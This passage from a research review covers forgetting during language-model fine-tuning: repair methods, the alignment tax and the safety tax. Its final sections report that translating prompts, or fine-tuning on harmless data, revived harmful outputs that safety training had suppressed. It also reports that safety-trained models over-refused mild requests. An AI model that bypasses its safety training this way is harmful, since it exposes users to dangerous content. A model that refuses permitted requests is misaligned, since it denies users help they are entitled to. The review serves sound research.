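Both students learned from their own text at the same learning rate, but only the student of the SFT teacher forgot much, so on-policy text is not enough to prevent forgetting. The teacher's training settings may also have contributed, because Xu and colleagues trained the SFT teacher at ten times the learning rate they used for reinforcement learning. A teacher trained at a lower rate might have caused less forgetting in its student. The researchers also moved the weights of SFT models partway back toward the base model. This could recover much of the lost ability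 while keeping much of the gain in mathematics, which suggests that SFT had changed the weights more than it needed to.

Xu and colleagues measured how much each model's predictions changed, using a symmetric variant of KL divergence. These changes tracked forgetting more consistently when measured on the other tests than on mathematics. With Qwen3 8B, reinforcement learning changed the predictions in mathematics by 0.035 nats and improved the other scores slightly. Learning from a larger base model changed them by only 0.006 nats but lowered the other scores by about a point. Under Shenfeld and colleagues' law, the second model should have forgotten less. The two studies measured distance differently, so this is not an exact test of the law, but a small change on the new task evidently doesn't guarantee retention.

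### An experiment to separate text from settings

Researchers could separate the explanations by varying the text and the training settings independently. They would train the same starting model on the same prompts, using demonstrations from another model, correct responses saved from the starting model, or responses the model writes during training. They would search equally thoroughly for good settings for each kind of text, choosing them by performance on one group of earlier abilities and measuring forgetting on another.

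Researchers would then compare runs with the same gain on the new task. If forgetting no longer depended on the text, the settings would be the main cause. If it still did, they would compare runs that also had the same KL divergence from the starting model. If the difference in forgetting then disappeared, the text would matter only because it determines how far the model moves. If the difference remained, that would suggest that something else in the text or the training signal contributes to forgetting.

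The experiment should also include larger models and longer sequences of tasks. Joshi and colleagues tested models only up to 14 billion parameters and sequences of up to three tasks. SFT's loss of 1.4 points on science is easy to overlook, but if each task added a loss of that size, the total would reach 28 points after twenty tasks.

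## Is a forgotten ability erased or only suppressed?

A low score after fine-tuning can mean that an ability has been erased from the weights or that it is still there but suppressed. An erased ability has to be trained again, perhaps on data the developer no longer has, while a suppressed one may come back with a few examples or a small edit. Easy recovery helps when the ability is useful, but a user or a later round of training could also revive an unwanted ability that the developer thought was gone. Some forgetting is probably erasure, especially in small models near their storage capacity.

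### Recovery without the original weights

Rewording a prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so any ability that rewording recovers was still in them. Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2023), in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*, argued that a model behaves as though it first infers which task a prompt calls for. Fine-tuning biases this inference toward the new task, especially for prompts that resemble the fine-tuning data. They therefore made prompts look unlike that data, for instance by translating them into another language and translating the answers back. This recovered some of the abilities that fine-tuned models seemed to have lost, such as picking up a pattern from examples in the prompt. It also made models produce harmful content that safety training had suppressed.

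Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, used artificial tasks so that they would know exactly what a model could do before fine-tuning. In one experiment, they trained a small transformer to count one letter in each string, almost always *a*, and then fine-tuned it to count *b*. In some versions, every fine-tuning string had exactly one more *b* than *a*, so the model could get the right answer by counting *a* and adding one. It seems to have learned this shortcut, because it failed on strings where the pattern did not hold.

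Jain and colleagues call such an addition a "wrapper" around the old ability. When they deleted between 5 and 15 neurons, the model could count a's again and got worse at the new task. They used the old task to choose which neurons to delete. But deleting neurons is very unlikely to create a counting procedure, so the old one had probably survived.

They also tested small language models that write children's stories. They fine-tuned the models to avoid plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. Brief training can teach a new ability as well as revive an old one, so they included a control model that had seen no twists in pretraining. At the start of retraining, the control and two of the six fine-tuned models put a twist in 12% of their stories. After 30 steps, those two put twists in 56% and 44% of their stories, and the control in 31%. After 3,000 steps the control had caught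 up, at 81%, but its loss never fell as low as that of the fine-tuned models.

Old abilities survived less reliably at higher learning rates. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned the counting models at one-tenth and one-hundredth of the average pretraining rate. When the old ability was of little real use for the new task, the old count was harder to read from the model's internal activity at the higher rate. A low learning rate may hide an ability that a higher one would damage, which helps only if the developer wants to keep that ability.

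In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested factual knowledge. They trained a language model from scratch on statements about 100,000 invented people, then taught it to answer questions about them. When they then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps.

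To find out whether the model still had the old facts, Zheng and colleagues retrained it briefly on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. It answered nearly all of the test questions correctly when retrained after the first 150 steps of training on the new people, and 96% when retrained at the end. The retraining questions did not contain the answers to the test questions, so those answers must have come from the model's weights. The researchers conclude that the model had lost "task alignment", the ability to apply its knowledge to a particular task, which they call spurious forgetting.

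Freezing the lowest layers during the later training raised accuracy on the old task from 11% to 44%, while the other remedies tested reached at most 22%. Even with freezing, the model answered more than half of the old questions incorrectly, although its knowledge was largely intact. A follow-up, *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025), claims that task alignment mostly affects the first few tokens of a response, which would explain why it is easy to disrupt and restore.

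### Facts that disappear and return during the same training

In some cases, fine-tuning first suppresses old facts and then restores some of them. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, trained a transformer on two groups of invented people, A and B. For each question, such as a person's hometown, the two groups' answers came from separate lists. They then fine-tuned the model on new people whose answers all came from B's lists. Recall of group A collapsed before the model had learned the new facts, partly recovered as it learned them, and then slowly declined. Group A never appeared in the fine-tuning data, so the facts that returned must have survived the collapse.

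The network represents all questions about hometowns in a similar way, so a training step that raises the scores of B's towns for one person raises them for everyone. Suppose the model gives someone from Boston these scores: Boston 5, Denver 2, Paris 1 and Rome 1. If fine-tuning on new people adds 6 to the scores of both Paris and Rome, the model no longer answers Boston. But it still ranks Boston above Denver, and subtracting 6 from Paris and Rome would restore the right answer.

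The recovery depends on normalisation, which rescales the network's internal features to a fixed size. As the shift that everyone shares grows, rescaling shrinks the features specific to each person. Early in fine-tuning this lowers the loss, because the new people's specific features lead to wrong answers. Once the model has learned the right features, shrinking them raises the loss, so training reverses the shift. Meanwhile, small changes specific to each old fact accumulate more slowly, and because nothing reverses them, they erase the facts permanently.

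To test the explanation, Palit and colleagues averaged the change in scores over everyone in group A and subtracted that average from each person's scores. The collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained. The correction was the same for everyone, so it could not have supplied any one person's hometown.

They then tested a pretrained model, OLMo 2 1B, and tracked facts that it could recall before fine-tuning. When the new facts concerned invented people with randomly assigned employers, cities and languages, recall of the old facts fell, recovered and then declined slowly. When the new facts matched real products to their manufacturers, recall of the old facts fell and never recovered. The researchers propose that a product's name gives a clue to the kind of company that makes it, so the shared shift continues to help and training does not reverse it. They caution that the two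 sets of new facts also differ in other ways and that they tested only one pretrained model.

Most of the facts that did not return were still recoverable. After training on real products, removing the largest singular component of the change that fine-tuning had made to each weight matrix restored most of the lost facts, while removing a random component of the same size made no difference. The edit reduced recall of the new facts, but once the model had partly learned them, the edited version recalled more old facts than an unedited version with the same accuracy on new ones. The edit requires the original weights, but it reverses only one direction of change in each matrix, so most of the detail about individual facts had probably survived.

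A higher learning rate deepened the collapse in the small transformer. Some of the forgetting that other researchers attribute to high learning rates may therefore be temporary.

### Does SFT mainly select a style?

If fine-tuning often leaves old abilities intact, it might not add many new ones either. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter Llama model on only 1,000 carefully chosen demonstrations and found that it answered a wide range of requests well. They proposed that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it which style and format to use with users.

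Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) supported this view in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They compared which next tokens base models and their chat versions preferred when given the same text. The two usually agreed, and many of the differences were in stylistic words, such as those that open a reply or introduce a warning. But a count of changed tokens can understate a change in behaviour, because a single token may determine whether a model refuses a request or gets a calculation right.

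Later results contradict the strong form of the claim. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026) tested eight models that other developers had fine-tuned on mathematical reasoning. The fine-tuned models averaged 56.0% accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition, compared with 11.3% for the models they started from. In programming, another eight models solved 55.5% of problems, up from 20.1%.

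One could defend the claim by treating long reasoning as a style that lets a model use skills it already had. This defence is less convincing for three models trained to estimate the nutrients in a meal, whose average error fell from 35.3 to 16.4. It cannot explain how a model learned new facts about the 2025 disasters through ordinary SFT in the self-distillation experiments. The much weaker claim that a thousand good demonstrations are enough to make a large base model a passable assistant may still be true.

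### Averaging the old and new weights

A developer who still has the original model can repair a fine-tuned one by mixing the two sets of weights. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, called this method WiSE-FT. With θ₀ for the original weights and θ₁ for the fine-tuned ones, the new weights are

θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁

Here α is the share of the fine-tuned model. If α is 0.5, a weight that fine-tuning moved from 0.50 to 0.58 becomes 0.54. Wortsman and colleagues recommend this value of α when there is no other information to guide the choice. The result is a single model that takes no longer to run than either original.

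A simple case shows why averaging the original and fine-tuned weights can be a good compromise. Suppose the old loss is lowest at the original weights θ₀, the new loss is lowest at the fine-tuned weights θ₁, and both rise with the square of the distance from their minima. The halfway model then has a quarter of the fine-tuned model's damage on the old task and keeps three-quarters of its improvement on the new one. Real losses are less regular, and averaging two separately trained networks usually produces one that performs no better than chance. Averaging works here because the fine-tuned model started from the original, and accuracy tends to stay high along the straight line between them.

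Wortsman and colleagues mainly tested CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them to captions. On six tests with unfamiliar kinds of images, averaging raised accuracy by 1.7 to 23.2 points over ordinary fine-tuning, while lowering accuracy on familiar kinds by at most 0.3 points. These tests all measured the same task under new conditions, so they don't show whether averaging preserves unrelated abilities. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) applied the method to language models, including Gemma 2 2B, to combine the accuracy of late SFT checkpoints with the more varied answers of early ones. The averaged models also learned more from later reinforcement learning, with less data. Averaging had also restored general ability in Lin and colleagues' medical experiments.

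None of this shows that the fine-tuned weights had kept the old abilities. Averaging reverses half of every weight change, so it could bring back an ability that fine-tuning had erased. Setting α to zero restores every old ability, but only by discarding the fine-tuned model.

### Keeping only the largest changes

Averaging also gives up some of what fine-tuning improved. Abro and Tahir (2026), in *Spectral Unforgetting*, tried to separate the useful changes from the harmful ones with DG-Hard. Like averaging, this method needs only the original and fine-tuned weights, with no data or further training. It splits the change in each weight matrix into singular components and discards the small ones. For a square matrix, it keeps only components with singular values more than about 2.86 times the median. The idea is that the new skill produces a few large components, while the randomness of training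 produces many small ones that can damage other abilities.

Researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct separately on each of seven tasks and tested the 14 resulting models on nine other benchmarks. Of the 126 scores, fine-tuning lowered 30 by at least three points, raised 55 by at least three and changed the other 41 by less than three.

| | DG-Hard | Weight averaging |
|---|---|---|
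| Share of the damage recovered | 80.9% | 76.3% |
| Share of gains on other benchmarks kept | 73.1% | 55.8% |
| Share of new-task accuracy kept | 97.3% | 97.5% |
| Unchanged scores that stayed less than 3 points below the original | 85.4% | 90.2% |

DG-Hard's main advantage is keeping more of the gains. About a fifth of the damage remained on average, and 6 of the 41 unchanged scores ended at least three points below the original model's. Averaging also recovered more of the most severe losses. In the worst case, training on medical questions cut Qwen's accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 93.0% to 1.1%. DG-Hard recovered 88% of that loss and averaging 92%.

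DG-Hard does nearly the opposite of the edit by Palit and colleagues, who removed the largest component and kept the rest. Both edits restored old abilities, so neither the small components nor the largest one is always the harmful part of an update. Differences between the experiments might explain this. For example, Palit and colleagues followed individual facts through training in a smaller model, while Abro and Tahir tested broad benchmarks after training. Weight averaging, which shrinks large and small components alike, repaired almost as much damage as DG-Hard, so the case for training noise as the main cause is not strong.

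### A repair that also teaches

*HyperRepair* (Tang, Wang et al., 2026) leaves the fine-tuned weights unchanged and attaches a small side network that corrects the model's features just before it predicts a token. The method first trains a separate side network for each of nine models fine-tuned with LoRA from the same base model. Each side network has a gate meant to apply the correction to general prompts but not to prompts from the model's specialist field. Another network then learns to generate a side network from how fine-tuning changed the model's internal activity on 150 general prompts. Repairing another model fine-tuned from the same base takes less than a minute and requires no data from its specialist field.

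On six models from fields that were not part of this training, the repaired versions averaged 93.4% of the base models' general score and kept 99.5% of the fine-tuned models' specialist score. Based on the published scores, the unrepaired models already reached about 82% of the base models' general score, so the repair recovered roughly three-fifths of the loss. The table shows results from three of the 15 general tests for models trained to classify contract clauses.

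| Model and test | Base model | Fine-tuned | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, ARC-Challenge (science) | 51.4% | 53.8% | 65.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MMLU | 71.8% | 55.0% | 62.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, HumanEval (code) | 56.1% | 22.0% | 34.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ARC-Challenge (science) | 54.7% | 40.1% | 49.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 64.0% | 28.1% | 28.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HumanEval (code) | 36.6% | 0.0% | 14.6% |

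Much of the coding ability stayed lost, and Llama's MMLU score remained close to the 25% expected from guessing. Qwen, however, finished well above its original score in science, which would be unlikely if the repair had only uncovered old knowledge. The side networks had learned from labelled examples for the same 15 tests, so some of the apparent recovery is new learning.

A failed repair also does not prove that an ability was erased. The repaired Llama model scored 81.3% on SciQ, another set of science questions, so it probably had not lost most of its knowledge of science, despite scoring near chance on MMLU. It may have had trouble with MMLU's answer format.

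### Letting the original model answer

SFT-as-context, a method from Tang, Hua and colleagues, uses the fine-tuned model without repairing it. The fine-tuned model first answers a query. The original model then receives the query and that answer, with instructions to treat the answer as helpful unless it contains concrete errors, and writes the final response. The method needs no training or access to the weights, but it requires running two models for every query.

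The tests covered 19 pairs of original and fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning had lowered general ability by an average of 33.2 points over 11 measures, and SFT-as-context recovered 94.2% of that loss while keeping 92.0% of the gains on the new tasks. Two of the measures, both from the three nutrition models, account for about two-fifths of the average drop, which would be about 24 points without them. These models were trained on English descriptions of meals. They gave a carbohydrate estimate even for the message "Hello, world!", and they answered in the language of the question only 1.9% of the time, down from 77.3%.

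SFT-as-context raised the rate of answers in the right language to 73.7%. Having the fine-tuned nutrition models reconsider their own first answers did not help, with a rate of only 1.3%. The improvement therefore came from the original model, not from the extra instructions or the second attempt, so it is not evidence of what the fine-tuned weights still contain. A fine-tuned model that responds to a greeting with a carbohydrate estimate may well still be able to recognise a greeting, but showing that would take a test on the fine-tuned model itself, such as rewording the prompt or retraining it briefly on examples that do not give away the answers.

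## Does learning from human demonstrations cost general ability?

Most of the fine-tuned models in the previous experiments learned a specialty, such as mathematics or contract law. Developers also use SFT to change how a model behaves toward all users, so that it follows instructions, avoids falsehoods and refuses to help with crimes. Researchers call the general ability that a model loses in this process the alignment tax.

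The tax matters because it can discourage people from training and using well-behaved models. If a well-behaved model is noticeably worse at programming or translation than a badly behaved one, customers have a reason to choose the second and developers have a reason to skimp on the training. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) made this argument in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper that introduced InstructGPT, and warned that a method with a high tax might not be adopted.

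### What to compare the finished model with

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax as a difference between two scores on a set of general tests:

tax = score of the pretrained model − score after safety training

Other papers measure the tax from a later baseline than the pretrained model. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the finished model with the reference model for preference training, and *SAVeR²* (2026) compares it with a reasoning model that has not yet had safety training. The choice of baseline can change the conclusion. Suppose a pretrained model scores 60, falls to 55 after SFT and recovers to 57 after preference training. The tax is 3 points measured from the pretrained model, but −2 points, an apparent gain, measured from the SFT model.

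Definitions also differ on whether a tax has to exist. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as a loss that safety fine-tuning "inevitably" causes, whereas *SAVeR²* counts a tax only if performance falls. The second definition is more useful because it lets experiments test whether a tax exists.

### Early tests with a prompt

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) at the AI company Anthropic measured the tax in models ranging from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They began each test with a 4,600-word prompt instead of fine-tuning the models on demonstrations. The prompt contained 14 invented conversations in which an assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate.

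The prompt made the smaller models considerably worse at two sets of Python problems, apparently by confusing them, but improved the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. It slightly lowered scores at every model size on Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. The formatting of the Lambada passages affected scores much more than the prompt did, so a small drop on such a test is weak evidence of lost ability.

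A prompt cannot cause forgetting, but the researchers also trained its effect into the weights, using what they called context distillation. With C for the prompt and X for ordinary text, the loss is

D(original model's predictions for X given C ‖ new model's predictions for X)

Context distillation differs from fine-tuning on the prompt itself. A model with the numbers 1 to 63 in its prompt predicts 64 next, whereas a model fine-tuned on that list does not predict 64 straight away, though it soon picks up the pattern once the counting continues. Context distillation also slightly reduced performance on Lambada. Askell and colleagues cautioned that more intensive training might reduce performance further, and neither of their methods involved imitating thousands of demonstrations.

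### How OpenAI trained InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues started with GPT-3 models of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters and hired about 40 contractors. The SFT training set had 12,725 prompts, of which contractors wrote 11,295 and customers submitted the rest. Most demonstrations were short, and half of those for the contractors' prompts had no more than 18 tokens.

The contractors then ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a separate reward model learned to predict these rankings. Finally, the language model wrote responses to about 31,000 customer prompts, and reinforcement learning with the PPO algorithm trained it to get higher scores from the reward model.

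The researchers ran SFT for 16 passes through the demonstrations. The loss on held-out demonstrations started to rise after the first pass, which would normally be a reason to stop, but further passes improved both the reward model's scores and human ratings. They therefore chose the final model by its reward score. The measures probably diverged because the loss depends on an annotator's exact words. A model can become overconfident in its own wording, which raises the loss, while its responses become more useful. None of these measures tests old abilities, so choosing the model this way did nothing to limit forgetting.

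The contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT, trained with the full procedure, to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. They also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter version to the largest GPT-3.

### What the demonstrations cost GPT-3

The researchers also ran the models on established language tests. The table gives scores out of 100 for the 175-billion-parameter models when the prompt included a few solved examples.

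| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| SQuADv2 (reading) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| QuAC (questions in a conversation) | 45.4 | 48.8 | 36.0 | 47.0 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

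SFT lowered scores by about four or five points on three of these tests and raised them slightly on the other two. Smaller models lost more in reading. SFT lowered SQuADv2 scores by 12.2 points at 1.3 billion parameters, 8.4 at 6 billion and 3.9 at 175 billion. There was no such trend on the other tests, and on HellaSwag the largest model lost the most.

Without solved examples in the prompt, SFT appears to have done far more damage on DROP, lowering the score from 27.5 to 15.8. With four solved passages in the prompt, the SFT model matched GPT-3. Four passages are hardly enough to teach a model to read, but they can show it what an answer should look like, so most of the apparent loss was probably a change in format.

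One DROP question asks which age group in a city had the second most people, and the expected answer is "25 to 44". Answers are scored by F1, which measures word overlap with the expected answer and penalises both missing and extra words. The reply "It was people aged 25 to 44" is right, but only three of its seven words match, so its F1 score is 60%. SFT teaches a model to write for people, who don't mind full sentences, so it can lower F1 scores even when the answers are right.

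The losses in translation and on HellaSwag are harder to explain this way. Translation scores still dropped when the model was given solved examples. HellaSwag compares the probabilities the model gives to several endings of a story, so the model writes nothing. Even here, training on assistant replies may have changed how the model predicts web text will continue without reducing its common sense.

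The table cannot show how much of the later damage came from reinforcement learning alone, because that stage did not start from the SFT model in the table. It started from a version trained for two passes through the demonstrations instead of 16, with 10% pretraining data mixed in. The researchers chose this version's learning rate for low loss on both held-out demonstrations and held-out pretraining text, much as Joshi and colleagues later recommended choosing settings for retention. They tried mixing in 0%, 10% and 50% pretraining data, and 10% gave the best starting point for reinforcement learning, though the final results did not depend much on the choice.

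### The pretraining term

To reduce the losses from reinforcement learning, Ouyang and colleagues added replay to its objective. The training maximises

average of [r(x, y) − β log (pθ(y | x) / p_SFT(y | x))] + γ × average of log pθ(z)

Here x is a customer's prompt, y is a response that the current model writes, and z is a text from GPT-3's pretraining data.

The first term, r(x, y), is the reward model's score. If one response scores one unit higher than another, the reward model predicts that annotators will prefer it 73% of the time.

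The second term compares the current model with the more gently trained SFT model. The logarithm, averaged over responses, is the KL divergence between them. With β at its usual value of 0.02, the penalty lowers the reward by 0.1 for a response that is about 150 times more probable than under the SFT model. The penalty was meant to stop the model from exploiting flaws in the reward model, so preserving old abilities would have been a side benefit.

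The last term rewards the model for assigning high probability to pretraining text. Its coefficient γ was 27.8. The researchers used eight pretraining examples for every response in reinforcement learning, which doubled the training time. With four, the pretraining loss often rose during training.

When the prompt included solved examples, the pretraining term recovered about three-quarters of the loss in translation and on DROP, and all of it on SQuADv2 and HellaSwag. Without examples, the largest model still scored 15.2 on DROP, against 27.5 for GPT-3, and about four points below GPT-3 on SQuADv2. Its DROP score with examples was 33.3, so format probably explains much of the DROP gap too. Annotators liked the model about as much with the term as without it.

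A stronger KL penalty was a poor substitute for the pretraining term. In tests with the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the researchers removed that term and raised β as high as 2, a hundred times the usual value. The scores on DROP and SQuADv2 never fully recovered, and the reward fell sharply. Using the original GPT-3 as the reference model did not help. At β = 2, the penalty for the response in the example above would be 10 units of reward instead of 0.1, which would outweigh almost any improvement. But like the KL penalty that Zhu and colleagues later tried, this one applies only to text from the new training, which was about 96% English.

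The damage from reinforcement learning is hard to reconcile with the view that on-policy training protects old abilities. PPO trains the model on its own responses, and here it also had a KL penalty, but translation still fell by 13 points. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, reinforcement learning barely reduced performance on other tasks. The difference may come from the reward. When a program checks the answer to a puzzle, the model can reach that answer in its usual way. A reward model trained on human rankings also scores tone, length and layout, so it can push every response in the same direction.

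These benchmarks may also not have mattered much to OpenAI's customers. Ouyang and colleagues note that classification and question answering made up about 18% of customers' use, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up 57%. Better instruction following was probably worth far more to most customers than a few points in reading comprehension, though a translation company might have cared more about the benchmarks.

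### Comparing the remedies on one problem

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, compared most of the remedies for forgetting on a single model, OpenLLaMA-3B, which they chose partly because its pretraining data was public. They first fine-tuned it on ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, and then trained it on human preferences for helpful and harmless answers. They measured the loss of general ability relative to the model after SFT, so their results leave out any ability it had already lost during SFT.

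Their main training method was rejection sampling. The current model writes several responses to each prompt, a reward model picks the best, and the model learns to imitate it before writing the next batch. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension steadily declined, while common sense improved at first and then declined. Here too, training on the model's own text caused the forgetting.

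The researchers tested these ways of reducing the loss:

- stopping the training early
- penalising the absolute or squared change in the weights
- penalising changes in the outputs
- training with LoRA
- averaging the weights from before and after preference training
- keeping a moving average of the weights during training

Each method has a setting that trades reward against retention of general ability, such as the strength of a penalty or the share of each model in the average. The researchers varied this setting and compared the results. All the methods reduced the loss of general ability, but they also reduced the reward. Simple weight averaging gave a better trade-off than nearly all the other methods.

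Lin and colleagues tested replay separately, with up to four times as much pretraining data as preference data. Averaging still did better on two of the three groups of tests. They suggest that replay fell short because the sample covered only about 0.01% of the pretraining data. Bethune and colleagues' success with very small samples casts doubt on that explanation, although they measured loss on general text, which may contain little translation. A KL penalty during PPO also did worse than averaging.

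The result does not contradict OpenAI's experience, because Ouyang and colleagues compared replay with a stronger KL penalty, not with averaging. Averaging also helps developers with limited resources because they can try several mixtures after training and keep the best.

Lin and colleagues also found that the effect of averaging depends on the layer. They divided the 26 layers into three groups and averaged one group at a time. Averaging only the layers nearest the input improved both the reward and the scores on general tests. They argue that these layers compute features that every task needs, such as representations of words, so the two models' versions can complement each other.

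They then searched for a separate mixing ratio for each group. On Zephyr-7B-β, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, this raised the win rate against GPT-4 from 8.1% to 9.3%, the reading score from 37.5 to 38.9 and the translation score from 36.6 to 37.2. The gains are small, and the researchers acknowledge that some of the tax remained.

### The safety tax on reasoning models

More recent work on the tax often concerns reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. Training for reasoning can weaken a model's refusals, so developers may follow it with safety training. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, measured how much ability models lose in that safety training. They fine-tuned all the weights of three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, each built from the same Qwen chat model, for five passes through 1,000 safety demonstrations.

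They compared two sets of demonstrated responses to harmful requests. In DirectRefusal, every response has the same short reasoning followed by a refusal. The responses from SafeChain, an existing dataset, contain long reasoning about the request. The table gives accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and the share of 1,000 harmful prompts that received a harmful answer.

| Reasoning model | GPQA: before / short refusals / long reasoning | Harmful answers: before / short refusals / long reasoning |
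|---|---|---|
| s1.1 | 58.6% / 35.4% / 51.5% | 60.4% / 0.8% / 30.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 55.6% / 40.4% / 54.5% | 50.7% / 6.3% / 42.1% |
| LIMO | 49.5% / 34.8% / 41.4% | 29.5% / 1.2% / 30.5% |

The short refusals almost eliminated harmful answers but lowered GPQA accuracy by about 15 to 23 points. Long reasoning improved safety less, with a smaller drop in accuracy. With LIMO, it did not improve safety, yet accuracy still fell by eight points.

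DeepSeek-R1-Distill lost only one point with SafeChain. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because a related DeepSeek model wrote the SafeChain responses, so they were close to what DeepSeek-R1-Distill would have written itself. This explanation fits the argument for training on on-policy text. But the model's harmful answers fell by less than nine points, so it may have retained more ability because training changed it less.

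The experiment is too limited to support the researchers' conclusion that a trade-off between safety and reasoning seems unavoidable when models are trained for one and then the other. They used only one learning rate, 5 × 10⁻⁵. Joshi and colleagues also saw heavy forgetting under SFT at that rate, until they switched to gentler settings. The safety data contained no ordinary questions with helpful answers, so the models got no practice in reasoning about science during safety training.

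The pattern of losses suggests that the models had partly stopped using an ability. All three were built from a Qwen chat model that scored 40.4% on GPQA before any reasoning training. After training on short refusals, one of them also scored 40.4%, and the other two scored about five points less. A model that had learned to cut its reasoning short would lose roughly what reasoning training had added. But on MATH500, a set of competition-style problems, s1.1 fell from 91.6% to 48.8%, well below the chat model's 65.2%. Shorter reasoning is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, unless the model also stopped showing the steps an ordinary chat model would write.

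Other researchers have proposed remedies similar to those for forgetting in general. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one that freezes the parameters most important for reasoning during safety training. It also cites evidence that shorter reasoning in the safety data can give a better trade-off. This seems to conflict with the results above, but short reasoning that responds to the particular request may well have a different effect from one fixed passage repeated a thousand times. *SAVeR²* uses SFT only as a warm-up to teach the model to reason about safety, then switches to reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can verify.

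### Refusals scored as errors

A refusal counts as a wrong answer on a benchmark, even if the model knows the answer. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and after safety training it refuses 20 of them and gets 48 of the other 80 right. Its score has fallen by 12 points, but it still answers 60% of the questions it attempts correctly. Its knowledge is probably intact, unless the questions it refused were ones it would have got wrong. The refusals still make the model less useful, but the remedy is to teach it when to refuse, which replaying pretraining text about chemistry would not do.

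Refusals are unlikely to explain most of InstructGPT's losses, because OpenAI told the contractors who labelled its training data to put helpfulness first. Refusals are a more serious concern with the reasoning models, which were trained for five passes on refusals alone. Huang and colleagues treat even a request for the "f word" in Spanish as harmful. A model that learns to refuse such mild questions could easily refuse one about toxic chemicals in a science test.

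Some recent studies therefore report refusals separately. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) examined publicly available fine-tuned versions of Llama and Qwen chat models. In both families, the fine-tuned versions scored about nine points lower in general ability than the original chat models. On a separate measure of excessive refusal, however, the Qwen versions were 20.1 points worse on average and the Llama versions 2.6 points better, a difference that a single combined score would have hidden. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) also reports changes in ability, coherence and refusal rate separately. Its ability tests include open-ended instruction-following because multiple-choice questions alone could miss a decline in that skill.

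Task format also matters. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) measured three tasks after preference training that included an SFT term to preserve earlier abilities. Performance fell by about 0.6 points in extracting information, which was too little to detect reliably, by 3.5 in producing JSON (a structured data format) and by 30.2 in a routing task. The order roughly followed how well each task's format matched the preference data. The average drop of 11 points is not close to the result for any of the three tasks.

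### Separating the cost of good behaviour from the rest of SFT

The tax at the SFT stage has become harder to measure because demonstrations now teach more than good behaviour. Developers often use millions of examples, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), and many of these teach mathematics or programming. Gains in mathematics, such as those Harmon and colleagues found, could therefore offset any harm from the examples of polite or cautious behaviour, so that an average over general tests would show no tax.

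A fairer test would train two models on the same mixture, but replace the behavioural examples in one with neutral text of the same length. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports a roughly similar comparison for pretraining. After the same later training, models pretrained with data meant to encourage aligned behaviour averaged 2 to 4 points lower on general benchmarks than models pretrained without it. Scores hardly changed on MMLU and IFEval but fell on some reasoning tests, such as PIQA. The researchers note that some of the models were also trained on their data in a different order, which could have caused part of the difference.

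## Does later fine-tuning remove safety behaviour?

Safety training is rarely the last training a model receives, because companies adapt chat models to their own work, either by downloading them or by using a developer's fine-tuning service. This later SFT can damage a model's refusals, like any other earlier behaviour. Regularisation meant to preserve refusals has to keep the model close to the aligned model, the version that has already had safety training, rather than to the base model, which never reliably refused harmful requests.

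### Harmless data, weaker refusals

In 2023, Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a chat model on ordinary, harmless datasets could weaken its refusals. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in Llama-2-7B-Chat. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4 judged the model's answers harmful for 1.5% of 330 harmful requests. The share rose to 23.4% after SFT on conversation summaries, 15.4% after SFT on database queries and 3.3% after SFT on grade-school mathematics. Google's Gemma-1.1-7B-IT stayed below 3% in all three cases.

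Results on newer models are mixed. In *Guardrails in Logit Space*, Bach and Tran (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B on the Alpaca instruction dataset, and its harmful answers rose from 1.4% to about 14%. In the same test, harmful answers from Llama 2 7B rose from zero to between 24% and 32%, depending on the LoRA rank.

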